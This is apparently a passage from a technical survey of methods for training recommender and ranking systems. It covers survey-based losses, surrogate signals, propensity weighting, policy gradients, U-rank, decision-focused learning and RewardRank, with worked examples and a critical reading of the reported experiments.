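L(behaviour) is a pairwise loss over videos that people treated differently, and L(answers) is the same loss over videos that they rated differently. L(transfer) carries what the answers taught over to the main model. For a video with a better rating (+) and one with a worse rating (−), it is

L(transfer) = −log σ( 0.1 × [ log(y₊/y₋) − log(s₊/s₋) ] )

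where y is the main model's score and s the score from the questionnaire parameters. Training raises y₊ relative to y₋, and pushes harder when the main model separates the two videos less clearly than the questionnaire parameters do. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses. Only y determines the order of the feed.

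Li, He and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the app. The control group used the same base model without EASQ.

| Measure | First part | Second part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

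The gains are small but consistent, and satisfaction rose without a loss of engagement. But the rate of positive or negative responses to the questionnaire also rose, by 1.6% and 1.7%, so the two groups' answers may have come from different kinds of people. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) warns that random assignment doesn't remove this bias when answering is optional. The groups are alike at the start, but a new ranker can change who responds.

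To check that the questionnaire was valid, the researchers compared the answers with behaviour and found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying. Some agreement is reassuring, but if the answers matched behaviour perfectly, the survey would provide no new information. The question measures an immediate impression, as intended, so it can miss the regret of someone who was satisfied with each of 80 videos but later wishes they had spent the evening differently.

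### Asking people to reflect while they browse

Compass, the browser extension for YouTube Shorts, asks people what they want from the feed as a whole. If a user asks to see more scientific facts, for example, the extension turns the request into a list of matching topics. While the user browses, it occasionally asks whether a borderline video fits, and it revises the list based on the answer.

Compass then changes the feed by removing unwanted videos and inserting wanted ones. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the last 48 hours match a preference, it also tries to influence YouTube's recommender by searching for matching videos and playing them in a background tab, as an interested viewer would.

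In the ten-day field study, Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven. People with the simpler version had to update their preferences on a separate page and restart the adjustment themselves. The researchers asked each participant to complete up to five half-hour sessions.

| Result | Compass | Simpler version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of feed matching "see more" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
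| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Average rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

The prompts were also a better source of data than a settings page. Compass users made 73 of their 92 refinements in the feed, while one person with the simpler version forgot it existed.

Compass inserted 107 videos, so the better match is unsurprising. The watch times are more informative, because people could have skipped those videos, yet matching videos made up a larger share of their watch time than of their feed. Compass users also rated their time as better spent, but neither that difference nor the difference in unwanted videos was statistically significant. The study had 15 participants, recruited through personal connections and word of mouth. It shows that prompts can help people get what they ask for, but it is too small to show whether they end up better off.

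### Early signals that stand in for late outcomes

A label that takes five months to arrive is of little use to a ranker that retrains every day. Teams therefore look for an early signal, often called a surrogate, that predicts the late outcome. Suppose 70% of people who save a post are still active after five months, compared with 50% of those who don't. If 10% of people save a post under the current ranker and 15% do under a new one, the predicted gain in the share still active after five months is 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point.

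This calculation assumes that the ranker affects the late outcome only through the early signal:

P(late outcome | signal, person, ranker) = P(late outcome | signal, person)

The assumption fails if the new ranker gets its extra saves from posts titled "Save this before it disappears". Such titles lead more people to save without making them more likely to stay, so the real gain is zero. The assumption also fails if the ranker tires people out in a way that saves don't reflect.

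Optimising a signal makes such failures more likely, because some ways of raising it give people no reason to come back. Clickbait is a familiar example, and it is why Netflix (2024) warns against pushing click-through rates too far. A team should therefore recalculate the 70% and 50% with data from the new ranker, which means waiting another five months.

Choosing the signal carefully also helps. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* looks for behaviour that predicts who will visit more often five months later. It compares people who visited equally often at the start, so that heavy users don't distort the result.

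Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, applied a similar idea at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins. They required each signal to predict later visits, be observable during or soon after a session, and remain predictive when combined with related signals. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and asked what distinguished the 4% who were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

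Raw activity was misleading. When the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen and compared the result with that person's recent norm, more clicks changed from a good sign to a bad one. Light browsing across many topics also became a bad sign, while saves, deep engagement across topics and moving from one Pin to related ones remained good signs. The model's AUC was 0.65 to 0.70, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen person who became active above one who didn't 65% to 70% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, so these signals leave much of the outcome unexplained.

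A signal that is a good proxy for the average user can mislead for a minority. Pinterest also used a negative signal, which at first counted any Pin that a user opened and closed in under one second. Overall home feed metrics improved, but engagement and retention declined among less active users. For them, the chance of a later save or click rose at around half a second, so the one-second limit penalised Pins they might have valued. After Pinterest lowered the limit to half a second for this group and retuned the weights, sessions with a meaningful action rose by 0.16%, and the trends in active users were positive for both groups.

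Retention is itself an imperfect measure of benefit, because people return out of habit. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, deal with part of this problem in Kuaishou's video search. They treat a quick return as a good sign unless the person immediately rewords the same query, which suggests that the search failed. Frequent users return quickly whatever they see, so the system divides the time until the next query by a typical gap for that person:

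score = exp( −(time until next query / typical gap) / T )

With T = 1, someone who returns after 6 hours scores 0.61 if their typical gap between visits is 12 hours and 0.14 if it is 3 hours. The score adjusts for how often someone normally visits, but it doesn't measure whether extra visits benefit them. If alarming videos make someone check the app twice as often, their score rises. A successful service can also lose visits, as when someone finds a job and stops using a job board.

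### Weighting examples by their predicted long-term worth

A team that has an early signal can use it to weight training examples. Pinterest doubled the weight of examples in which someone engaged with a Pin outside their established interests. Saves on the home feed rose by 0.42%, and the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of interest rose by 0.18%.

In general, a reward-weighted version of the listwise loss is

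L = −Σₙ wₙ log(share of the item chosen in example n)

where wₙ is the predicted long-term worth of that choice. Suppose that among 100 similar viewers, 70 play another episode of a familiar series and 30 try a new documentary. Without weights, training pushes the two shares towards 0.70 and 0.30, and the series ranks first. If the episode has a weight of 0.5 and the documentary a weight of 2, their totals are 35 and 60. The best shares become 35/95 = 0.37 and 60/95 = 0.63, so the documentary ranks first. The shares are no longer calibrated probabilities of a play, so a later step that needs such probabilities can't use them.

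Netflix uses this kind of loss in GenRec, a ranker built on a large language model (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, *GenRec*, 2026). The system writes out a member's viewing history and context as text. The language model turns this text into a list of numbers, which a final layer uses to score the whole catalogue in one pass. Netflix first trains the language model on its own data about members and titles, then trains it for ranking, combining the ranking loss with a language-modelling loss that preserves the model's ability to process text.

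Separate reward models set the weights, giving more to viewing that tends to precede return visits, exploration of the catalogue or sustained engagement. Other rewards rebalance films, games, live events and podcasts to meet business goals. Netflix combines all these rewards into one weight per example, so a high weight may reflect expected satisfaction or the company's wish to promote games. Reinforcement learning, which would train on the rewards more directly, gave further gains in early experiments, but Netflix considered it too expensive for now.

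In offline tests, GenRec improved mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right title) by about 1.6%, with about 40 times fewer labelled examples in the ranking stage. Netflix then compared it with the existing ranker for four weeks on about 10% of its traffic. Netflix's core metric rose by 0.006%, which was statistically significant. The paper doesn't name the metric. If it were the share of members who stay subscribed, and that share were 90%, the gain would be 54 members per million.

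The experiment replaced the entire ranker, including its inputs, architecture and training data. It therefore can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the reward weights. The weights also apply only to choices in the log, so they can't measure the value of a title the old system never showed.

### Estimating what a recommendation changes

As in the earlier example of repliers and heavy users, behaviour can predict retention without causing it. To avoid mistaking correlation for causation, a ranker needs to estimate how much a recommendation improves the outcome.

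YouTube's Learned Ranking Function was an earlier step in this direction. It replaced a hand-designed formula whose parameters YouTube had tuned by Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe small neural networks that take predictions of behaviour as inputs. The networks estimate a person's future satisfaction across YouTube if they click a video and if they leave the page without clicking. The difference is the video's lift, and the system sorts by

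P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

This is the earlier rule for readers who may leave, c × u / (c + g), with lift as u, the value of a click. Suppose someone will get 30 units of satisfaction from YouTube even if they leave this page. Clicking video A raises that to 32 units, and clicking video B raises it to 40, so the lifts are 2 and 10. If c / (c + g) is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, A scores 0.5 × 2 = 1 and B scores 0.2 × 10 = 2, so B ranks first. Without subtracting the 30 units, A would score 0.5 × 32 = 16 and B would score 0.2 × 40 = 8, so A would rank first.

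The initial version beat the old formula by 0.21% on a measure of long-term satisfaction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. Accounting for people who leave the page added 0.66%. When the engineers set the value of leaving to zero, satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, although satisfaction from recommendations on the page itself rose by 0.2%. Without subtracting that value, the page was credited with viewing that would have happened elsewhere on YouTube. But lift compares people who clicked with people who left, and those who clicked may have had more time to watch. The model can adjust for such differences only if its inputs capture them.

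Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, build the estimate of cause and effect into the training loss for product search at Alibaba. The outcome is a shopper's total spending over four days, but the ranker has to score individual products. The method has four steps:

1. For each search, a network chooses weights for 17 existing predictions, such as the chance of a click or of a purchase above a certain price. The weighted sum gives each product a new score.
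2. The system averages this score over everything the shopper saw that day and adjusts the average to what it would be after 100 products. The result is P.
3. A second network predicts the shopper's four-day spending Y from P and the shopper's features.
4. The first network changes its weights so that predicted spending rises as much as possible when P rises by 5%.

The researchers measure success by the relative effect on spending:

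effect = E[ Y(1.05P) − Y(P) ] / E[ Y(P) ]

Training the score to correlate with predicted spending gave an effect of 0.022, meaning that a 5% rise in P would raise spending by 2.2%. Training on the estimated change raised the effect to 0.031. Adding a ranking loss, which rewards the score for being unusually high for a shopper's type when the shopper's spending is also unusually high for that type, raised it to 0.053. The ranking loss alone reached 0.048, so most of the improvement seems to be available from a better-adjusted correlation, without training on the estimated change.

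These effects are also estimates from past logs. Someone furnishing a new flat may both see more expensive products and spend more. If the features don't record the new flat, the second network would attribute the extra spending to P, a limitation that Zhang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

Their online test lasted 41 days and compared the new score with a conventional prediction of purchase value. Spending and clicks each rose by 0.36%, and purchases rose by 0.12%. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The test supports the new score as a whole, but it did not include a version trained only on correlation, so it can't show that the causal method was responsible for the gains. The result also covers only four days of spending, which may include purchases that people regret. The researchers suggest randomly varying how much the new score counts in the ranking to get more direct evidence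 of its effect on spending.

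## Training a ranker to maximise a chosen utility

A ranker that uses weighted scores or early signals still predicts something about each item and sorts by the result. A team can instead train the ranker directly on the utility of the slates it produces. This is hard because sorting has no useful gradient and the log records utility only for the slate shown on each visit.

Maximising a chosen utility poses the same gradient problem as maximising NDCG, because a tiny change in the scores almost never changes the order and so almost never changes the utility. *SoftSort* (Prillo and Eisenschlos, 2020) proposes a smooth approximation of sorting to avoid this problem.

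The problem with the log gets worse as slates get longer, since a visitor sees only one of the 40,320 possible orders of eight items. Training methods differ mainly in how they estimate the utility of the orders that nobody saw.

### Inverse propensity weighting

If the old policy chose slates at random with known probabilities, a team can reweight the log to resemble what the new policy would have shown:

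V̂(new policy) = (1/N) Σₙ uₙ × P_new(slate n) / P_old(slate n)

Here uₙ is the utility of visit n. The probability in the denominator is called the propensity, which gives the method its name.

Suppose an app has two articles, A and B, and a visit succeeds if the reader opens at least one. In 1,000 visits, the old policy put A first 90% of the time and B first the other 10%.

| Order | Visits | Successes | Weight if the new policy shows each order half the time |
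| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 900 | 270 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 |
| B, A | 100 | 40 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |

The estimate is (270 × 0.556 + 40 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.35, compared with a success rate of 0.31 under the old policy. It is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many such logs. But more than half of it comes from 40 visits. If that row had by chance contained 50 successes instead of 40, the estimate would have been 0.40.

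With eight items, almost every order is rare in the log or missing from it. Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardRank* that production rankers are usually deterministic, because companies want them to be stable. Every slate except the one the ranker shows then has a propensity of zero, so the log contains no evidence about the others.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, avoid this problem by weighting individual clicks instead of whole slates. They use the earlier formula for the chance of a click and divide each click by the probability of looking at its place. Bhatt and colleagues use a set of such probabilities for Baidu's search results: 1 for first place, 0.41 for third and 0.12 for eighth. Suppose an article appears in third place 10,000 times and gets 829 clicks. Each click counts as 1/0.4145 =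 2.41, so the estimated relevance is 829 × 2.41 / 10,000 = 0.20, and the article should get about 2,000 clicks in first place. The same weights can go into a listwise loss:

L = −Σ(clicked items) log(share of the item) / P(look at its place)

This version works with a deterministic log, because people see every position at least sometimes. Its estimates still have high variance at low positions. After 1,000 views of an article with a relevance of 0.20, the standard error is 0.013 in first position and 0.041 in eighth. The estimates also depend on the click model. If a striking picture draws attention to the eighth position, dividing by 0.12 overstates the article's relevance.

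To make training on small logs safer, Gupta proposes maximising a lower bound on the new policy's utility, which is the weighted estimate minus a penalty for showing items much more or less than the old policy did. The penalty dominates when there is little data, which keeps the ranker close to the old policy, and shrinks as data accumulate. In simulations on three public datasets, the safe ranker matched the old policy after about 400 interactions and eventually performed as well as the standard method. The guarantee depends on the click model, so Gupta also developed a version that limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one, whatever users do. This version matched the old policy within a few hundred queries, even with simulated clicks designed to mislead it.

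Another way to reduce variance is to combine the weights with a model that predicts utility. This doubly robust estimate is

(average predicted utility of the new policy's slates) + (1/N) Σₙ weightₙ × (uₙ − predicted utility of slate n)

Suppose a model correctly predicts a success rate of 0.30 for the order A, B but predicts 0.50 for B, A, where the logged rate is 0.40. Its average prediction for the new policy is 0.40. The 100 visits with B first had 10 fewer successes than predicted, and each has a weight of 5, so the correction is −10 × 5 / 1,000 = −0.05 and the estimate is again 0.35. This doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. But *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026), which compares these estimators on ranking software tools for AI agents, rejects the claim that the doubly robust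 method is always better for either training or evaluation.

### Policy gradients over Plackett–Luce rankings

A ranker can get around the missing gradient by ranking at random. In a Plackett–Luce policy, the scores determine the probability of each order. The policy draws the first item with probabilities equal to the softmax shares, removes it, draws the second from the remaining items, and so on:

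P(order) = Πₖ e^(score of the item in place k) / Σ e^(scores of the items not yet placed)

For the scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 from the first example, the order B, A, C has probability 0.33 × 0.82 = 0.27. Raising B's score slightly makes orders with B near the top slightly more likely, so the expected utility changes smoothly even though each sampled slate has a fixed order. Its gradient is

∇V = E[ (U(order) − b) × ∇ log P(order) ]

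where b is a baseline, such as the average utility, that reduces variance. Training samples a few orders, obtains a utility for each, and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If the order B, A, C has a utility of 1 and the baseline is 0.4, this one sample pushes B's score up by 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.40, A's down by 0.22 and C's down by 0.18, all multiplied by the learning rate.

The utility can be anything that assigns a number to a slate, and it doesn't have to be differentiable. The number can come from real users, who will then see many poor slates during training. It can also come from logged data with propensity weights or from a reward model.

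The exact gradient sums over every possible order of the items, so training relies on samples, and a few samples give a noisy estimate. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (Oosterhuis, 2021) introduced PL-Rank, which uses the structure of ranking metrics to learn more from each sample. It reached better results faster than ordinary policy gradients. However, this advantage depends on the utility having a known structure, as DCG does, so it doesn't extend to a reward model that scores a whole slate at once.

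### U-rank: weighting pairs by the utility they would gain

Dai, Hou and colleagues (2020) dealt with a utility that lies between DCG and an arbitrary function of the slate in *U-rank*. They collected 120 days of clicks on random recommendations in an app store and found that some apps lose more clicks than others when they move down. App 2 had a higher click rate than App 3, so a ranker that sorts by relevance would put App 2 second and App 3 third. Swapping them raises App 3's click rate by 0.019 and lowers App 2's by only 0.010, a net gain of 0.009 clicks per visit. Sorting by relevance misses this gain because attention depends on the app as well as on its position.

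The utility is the expected value of all clicks,

U = Σᵢ P(click on item i in place kᵢ) × bᵢ

where bᵢ is what a click on item i is worth, for example an advertiser's bid. Training has five steps:

1. Train a click model that predicts each item's click probability in every place.
2. For each logged click, estimate what the item would be worth in another place k: u(i, k) = bᵢ × P(click in place k) / P(click in the logged place). Items without a click get zero.
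3. Sort the items by the ranker's current scores, and compute how much utility each pair would gain by swapping places: ΔUtil(i, j) = u(i, kⱼ) + u(j, kᵢ) − u(i, kᵢ) − u(j, kⱼ).
4. Adjust the scores to reduce L = Σ ΔUtil(i, j) × log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), where i is the lower item of each pair.
5. Sort again and repeat.

The formula in step 2 is inverse propensity weighting with a separate propensity for each item, and it is unbiased if the click model is correct. The loss resembles LambdaRank's, but LambdaRank uses labels to determine which item of a pair belongs higher, while U-rank uses the sign of ΔUtil. For the two apps, ΔUtil is +0.009, so training raises App 3's score relative to App 2's. An assignment algorithm could find the best placement exactly, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of items. U-rank only has to score and sort the items when a request arrives.

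Dai and colleagues tested U-rank on public search datasets with simulated clicks, in which attention depended on both an item's position and the item itself. On a Microsoft dataset, U-rank received 0.903 clicks per query, while LambdaRank received 0.882, even though LambdaRank had the true viewing probabilities. LambdaRank ranked items better by relevance, with an NDCG of 0.748 compared with 0.725 for U-rank. In this test, the order that maximised clicks therefore differed from the order of relevance.

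A live test in an app store then compared U-rank with the existing ranker, with 15% of users in each group. Both groups got the existing ranker for seven days, then one group got U-rank for ten days, then both got the existing ranker for another seven. With U-rank, downloads per impression rose by an average of 19.2% and downloads per visitor by 20.8%. The gains disappeared when U-rank was withdrawn, and differences between the groups stayed within 8% when both had the same ranker, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The existing ranker scored every app as if it were in first place, ignoring differences in how position affects each app. A team whose ranker already accounts for these differences should expect a smaller gain.

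U-rank's utility is still a sum over items. It can account for an app whose icon attracts attention in fourth place, but not for a fourth app that duplicates the third.

### Decision-focused learning

In the U-rank experiments, Dai and colleagues tried two designs for the click model, and the one that predicted clicks better produced a worse ranker. The second design had an AUC of 0.693 on test data, compared with 0.684 for the first, but the ranker trained with it received 0.852 clicks per query instead of 0.903.

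Decision-focused learning trains a predictive model by the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions. For a ranker, the decision loss is

loss = U(best slate given the true values) − U(slate chosen using the predicted values)

Suppose the news app has only one slot for its three articles, whose true values are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40. A model that predicts 0.56, 0.57 and 0.40 has a squared error of 0.002, but it selects the second article, so its decision loss is 0.05. A model that predicts 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 has a squared error of 0.18 but a decision loss of zero. *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization* (2026) describes decision-focused learning as a kind of learning to rank, because the model only needs to place the best decision above the others, even if its numbers are wrong. Those numbers may therefore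 be useless to a later step that needs calibrated probabilities.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) explains when this approach is worthwhile, using the example of a driver choosing between two routes. One route always costs 1, and the other's cost depends on conditions summarised by a number x. A driver who relied on the straight line that best fits the cost data would switch routes at about x = 4, but the right point is about x = 1. Another line fits the data less well but puts the switch in the right place. The decision loss helps here because no straight line fits the true costs, so the model must make errors somewhere. If the model can represent the true costs, ordinary prediction usually learns faster, because the decision loss discards information about how wrong each prediction was.

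Liu also shows that accurate expected values are enough to make the best decision when the utility is a weighted sum of the unknown values. This supports the earlier case for predicting first and deciding later, but the result doesn't extend to utilities in which items interact.

The two-route example also suggests which data to collect. Costs at x = 6 improve the fit of the line, but the driver already knows which route to take there. Similarly, a recommender team that can show random slates to a few users will learn more where the choice between items is close than where it is obvious.

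Like sorting, the decision loss has a zero gradient, because the chosen slate jumps from one option to another. Researchers use smooth surrogates, but many of these solve the decision problem again at every training step. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) reduces this computation by solving the problem only periodically and training on a simpler loss in between. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, found that training on the ordinary prediction loss is also more stable. They combine the gradients of the two losses and reduce the influence of the prediction loss during training, which led to better decisions than using the decision loss alone.

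The decision loss is also difficult to apply to recommenders because it requires the true value of every option. A delivery company can look up yesterday's travel times on roads its vans didn't take, but a news app has no data on whether a reader would have liked an article it didn't show them.

### A reward model with soft sorting

A reward model can supply the missing values by predicting the utility of any slate, including those that nobody saw. Ai and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for goals such as satisfaction, which have no known formula. They suggested learning an approximation of the goal from logged lists and training a ranker to maximise that approximation, using a differentiable form of ranking. RewardRank, by Bhatt and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and Amazon, applies the idea in two stages.

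In the first stage, a reward model learns from the log. It takes the query, the items and their order, and outputs û, the predicted chance that the visit succeeds, for instance with at least one click. The model is a transformer that processes all the items together, so a prediction can depend on whether neighbouring items are similar. Training minimises the pointwise loss described earlier, with the outcome of the whole visit as the label, plus a second loss for predicting which items people clicked. The reward model's parameters then stay fixed.

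In the second stage, a ranker scores the items and learns to produce slates with high predicted utility. SoftSort makes this possible by replacing each place in the slate with a blend of items. The share of item i in place k is

share(i, k) = e^(−|sᵢ − s₍ₖ₎| / τ) / Σⱼ e^(−|sⱼ − s₍ₖ₎| / τ)

where s₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest score and τ is a temperature that controls how much the items blend. With scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the shares are:

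| Place | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The model represents each item as a list of numbers, and the reward model receives a weighted average of these lists for each place in the ranking. If B's score rises from 1.5 to 1.6, its share of first place rises from 0.26 to 0.30. The order of the items hasn't changed, but the predicted utility has, so there is a gradient. As τ approaches zero, the weighted averages turn into the ordinary sorted list, which is the only version users see.

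Soft sorting calls the reward model once per training step and uses no random samples, so its gradients have low variance, but it introduces bias. The reward model was trained on real items and has to score mixtures, such as an article that is 71% A and 26% B. Bhatt and colleagues assume that a ranker trained on these mixtures will also do well with real slates.

To limit the damage from a faulty reward model, they weight each training example by

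w = 1 − λ|u − û|

where u is the logged outcome and û is the prediction for the logged slate. With their chosen λ of 0.7, a visit with a prediction of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.93 if it succeeded and 0.37 if it failed. The idea is that a model that was wrong about the logged slate is probably also wrong about other orders of the same items.

This is a weak safeguard. If a slate succeeds half the time and the model correctly predicts 0.5, the weight is 0.65 whether or not the visit succeeds, so the formula penalises visits that are hard to predict even when the model is right. The weight also stays the same whichever order the ranker tries, so it affects how much each visit counts in training but doesn't discourage the ranker from choosing unfamiliar slates that the reward model overrates.

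### How RewardRank performed

Bhatt and colleagues tested RewardRank with two kinds of simulated user, which let them evaluate slates that no real person had seen. The rankers and reward models were transformers with about 110 million parameters.

The click simulation used Baidu-ULTR, a dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu, with about 1.9 million result lists for training and 590,000 for validation and testing. An existing click model simulated the users' clicks. As before, it multiplies the chance that a user looks at a result by the result's relevance. The utility is the chance of at least one click.

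The purchase simulation used shopping queries from Amazon. The researchers put eight products per query into random orders, which produced about 392,000 training lists. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simulated a shopper's decision about whether to buy anything from each list.

| Method | Chance of a click | NDCG (clicks) | Chance of a purchase | NDCG (purchases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
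| Original order | 0.475 | 0.211 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| ListNet | 0.523 | 0.376 | 0.521 | 0.405 |
| ListMLE | 0.522 | 0.377 | 0.522 | 0.402 |
| LambdaRank | 0.524 | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.406 |
| PiRank | 0.525 | 0.378 | 0.528 | 0.408 |
| Reward model with pair swaps | 0.462 | 0.315 | 0.471 | 0.401 |
| Reward model with policy gradients | 0.501 | 0.327 | 0.489 | 0.402 |
| RewardRank | **0.536** | 0.370 | **0.561** | 0.401 |
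| Best possible | 0.553 | – | – | – |

RewardRank had the highest utility in both tests, although its NDCG was lower than PiRank's. PiRank, the best conventional method, also uses soft sorting, but to maximise a smooth version of NDCG. The paper's text gives purchase rates of 0.500 to 0.513 for the conventional methods, which do not match those in its table.

Bhatt and colleagues trained a Plackett–Luce ranker on a reward model, but it did worse than every conventional method. Its click probability rose from 0.481 with one sampled order per step to 0.501 with ten, which suggests that noisy gradients were part of the problem. Training took about 16 hours, compared with 7 for RewardRank and 6 for PiRank. The pair-swap method tried only small changes to the logged order and took 34 hours. It reached a click probability of 0.521 when it started from a trained PiRank ranker.

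In the click simulation, clicks are independent and attention depends only on position, so by the earlier swap argument, sorting by relevance is optimal. The researchers computed the best possible score, 0.553, by sorting this way. RewardRank's higher score therefore shows that it came closer to this order than the other methods did, not that a utility-trained ranker found a better kind of order. Its lead of 0.011 over PiRank is about 40% of the gap between PiRank and the optimum.

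RewardRank may have learned the order better because its reward model takes each item's position as an input and can separate its effect from relevance. The conventional methods learned from individual clicks, which partly reflect the old positions. A listwise loss with inverse propensity weights would have been a fairer baseline, but the click simulation didn't include one. The lower NDCG has a similar explanation. The researchers computed it from clicks on the original lists, so keeping items near the top raises the score if they got clicks because they were already there.

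Removing the loss for individual items lowered RewardRank's chance of a click to 0.528, only 0.003 above PiRank. Most of its lead in this test therefore depended on the item-by-item labels that conventional methods use, not only on the utility of the whole slate. The misspecification weight had a smaller effect here, raising the score from 0.533 to 0.536. In the purchase test, it raised the score from 0.551 to 0.561.

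In the purchase simulation, ordering products by relevance isn't necessarily best, because the prompt instructs the language model to be frugal, pay less attention to lower positions, and be less likely to buy when neighbouring products share a brand or have similar colours. RewardRank's lead over PiRank, 0.561 to 0.528, is well outside the reported margins of ±0.008 and ±0.007. This shows that the method can learn preferences about whole lists from yes-or-no outcomes when such preferences exist. But the researchers wrote these preferences into the prompt, and the same prompt produced both the training labels and the final scores, so the test can't show whether, or how much, human shoppers care about the colours of neighbouring products.

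An example in the paper shows how unreliable the simulated shopper can be. For a query about iPhone screen protectors, the model's answer to the original list was not to buy, partly because many of the products were clear. When RewardRank reordered the same eight products, the model's answer was to buy, with the explanation that people want screen protectors to be transparent.

Bhatt and colleagues also trained rankers on real clicks from Baidu and compared the results with relevance grades from human judges. For the top five results, RewardRank had a DCG of 5.83, compared with 5.45 for LambdaRank and 5.20 for a listwise loss with propensity weights. For the top ten, RewardRank had 8.42 and LambdaRank had 8.23. This test is the best evidence that the method works on real behaviour, and it includes the comparison missing from the simulation. However, it measures relevance, so it can't show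 whether users clicked more or were more satisfied.

### Later tests with live users

Several companies have since tested related methods on their customers. ByteDance's *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a shopping recommender that combines products, short videos, livestreams and adverts in one slate. A reward model learns to predict clicks, orders and sales value for complete slates, and a separate model estimates repeat purchases within 14 days. The ranker builds a slate one item at a time. As in a Plackett–Luce policy, each choice is random, but here the probabilities of the remaining items change after every choice. During training, the ranker samples 32 slates per request and is updated to make those with above-average rewards more likely.

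The rewards combine the four predictions with a weighted geometric mean, so a high score on one goal can't easily make up for a very low score on another. For example, with two equally weighted goals, a slate that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while a slate that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5. An ordinary average would give both slates 0.5.

In a week-long randomised test, sales value per user rose by 2.63% and the rate of repeat purchases by 2.03%, both statistically significant. The control group's system already generated several slates and used an evaluator to pick one. The test therefore compares two ways of optimising whole slates and doesn't measure the benefit over a generic ranking loss.

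The same work shows that reward models with similar accuracy on the log can make different predictions for new orders. A model that scored the slate as a whole and one that added up predictions for individual items were almost equally good at predicting which logged slates would get a click, with AUCs of 0.8162 and 0.8154. But when the researchers swapped the first and last items, the whole-slate model's score for sales changed by 0.157, while the scores of two additive models changed by about 0.01 or less. Users never saw these reordered slates, so the log can't be used to determine which model was right.

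A ranker trained on a single reward model improved the predicted sales score by 33.7% offline, compared with 28.7% for one trained on three reward models with a small penalty where they disagreed. With real users, the three-model ranker did better, raising sales value by 2.63% compared with 1.41% for the single-model ranker. The single-model ranker may have exploited errors in its reward model, a problem known as over-optimisation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because averaging three models reduces error by itself.

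*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar gap between reward-model scores and engagement. Training a ranker with policy gradients improved its reward-model scores but did not significantly change three measures of engagement. When the researchers restricted the policy-gradient updates to examples where the reward model seemed reliable, all three measures rose significantly, by 0.27% to 0.43%. The two versions ran in different weeks, each with its own control group, so the comparison between them is less certain than either result.

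*DeGRe* (2026) comes closer to comparing whole-slate training with item scoring. In an eight-day test on 2% of traffic at Taobao Flash Shopping, a generator trained with a slate evaluator produced 1.0% more orders and 2.99% more sales value than an established reranker. The reranker takes the rest of the list into account but still scores items and sorts them.

A service can also search for a good slate when a request arrives, without training a ranker to produce it. *Fast and Feasible* (2026) tests a search for the order with the highest expected advertising revenue among those that meet the platform's rules. In a 14-day test covering about 56 million queries, revenue rose by 2.0% (±0.4%), compared with an offline estimate of 2.6%. This kind of search avoids differentiating through the sort, but it needs good predictions for every order it considers and takes time on each request.

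### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on whether items affect each other's value and on how much randomness the log contains. If a slate's value is the sum of its items' values and attention depends only on position, a well-trained conventional ranker with a position correction may be enough. Teams can also combine methods, as ByteDance did with a reward model and policy gradients. Showing random orders to a small share of users helps with any method, because it provides propensities for weighting and gives a reward model training data on slates that the old policy never showed.

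| Method | What it needs | Bias | Variance | When to choose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse propensity weighting | Known probabilities of showing each slate, or a click model | None if the probabilities are right | High for rare slates and low places | The log is large and the new policy is close to the old one |
| Plackett–Luce policy gradient | A utility for each sampled slate, from users or a reward model | None with live outcomes; otherwise any error in the reward model | High with few samples | The team can experiment live, or the utility has no gradient |
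| U-rank | Click probabilities for each item in each place | Errors in the click model; ignores effects between items | Lower than weighting whole slates | Values add up, but some items are more sensitive to position |
| Decision-focused learning | The true value of every option and a way to find the best decision | Favours good decisions over accurate predictions | Often higher than ordinary prediction | The model is too simple to predict well everywhere |
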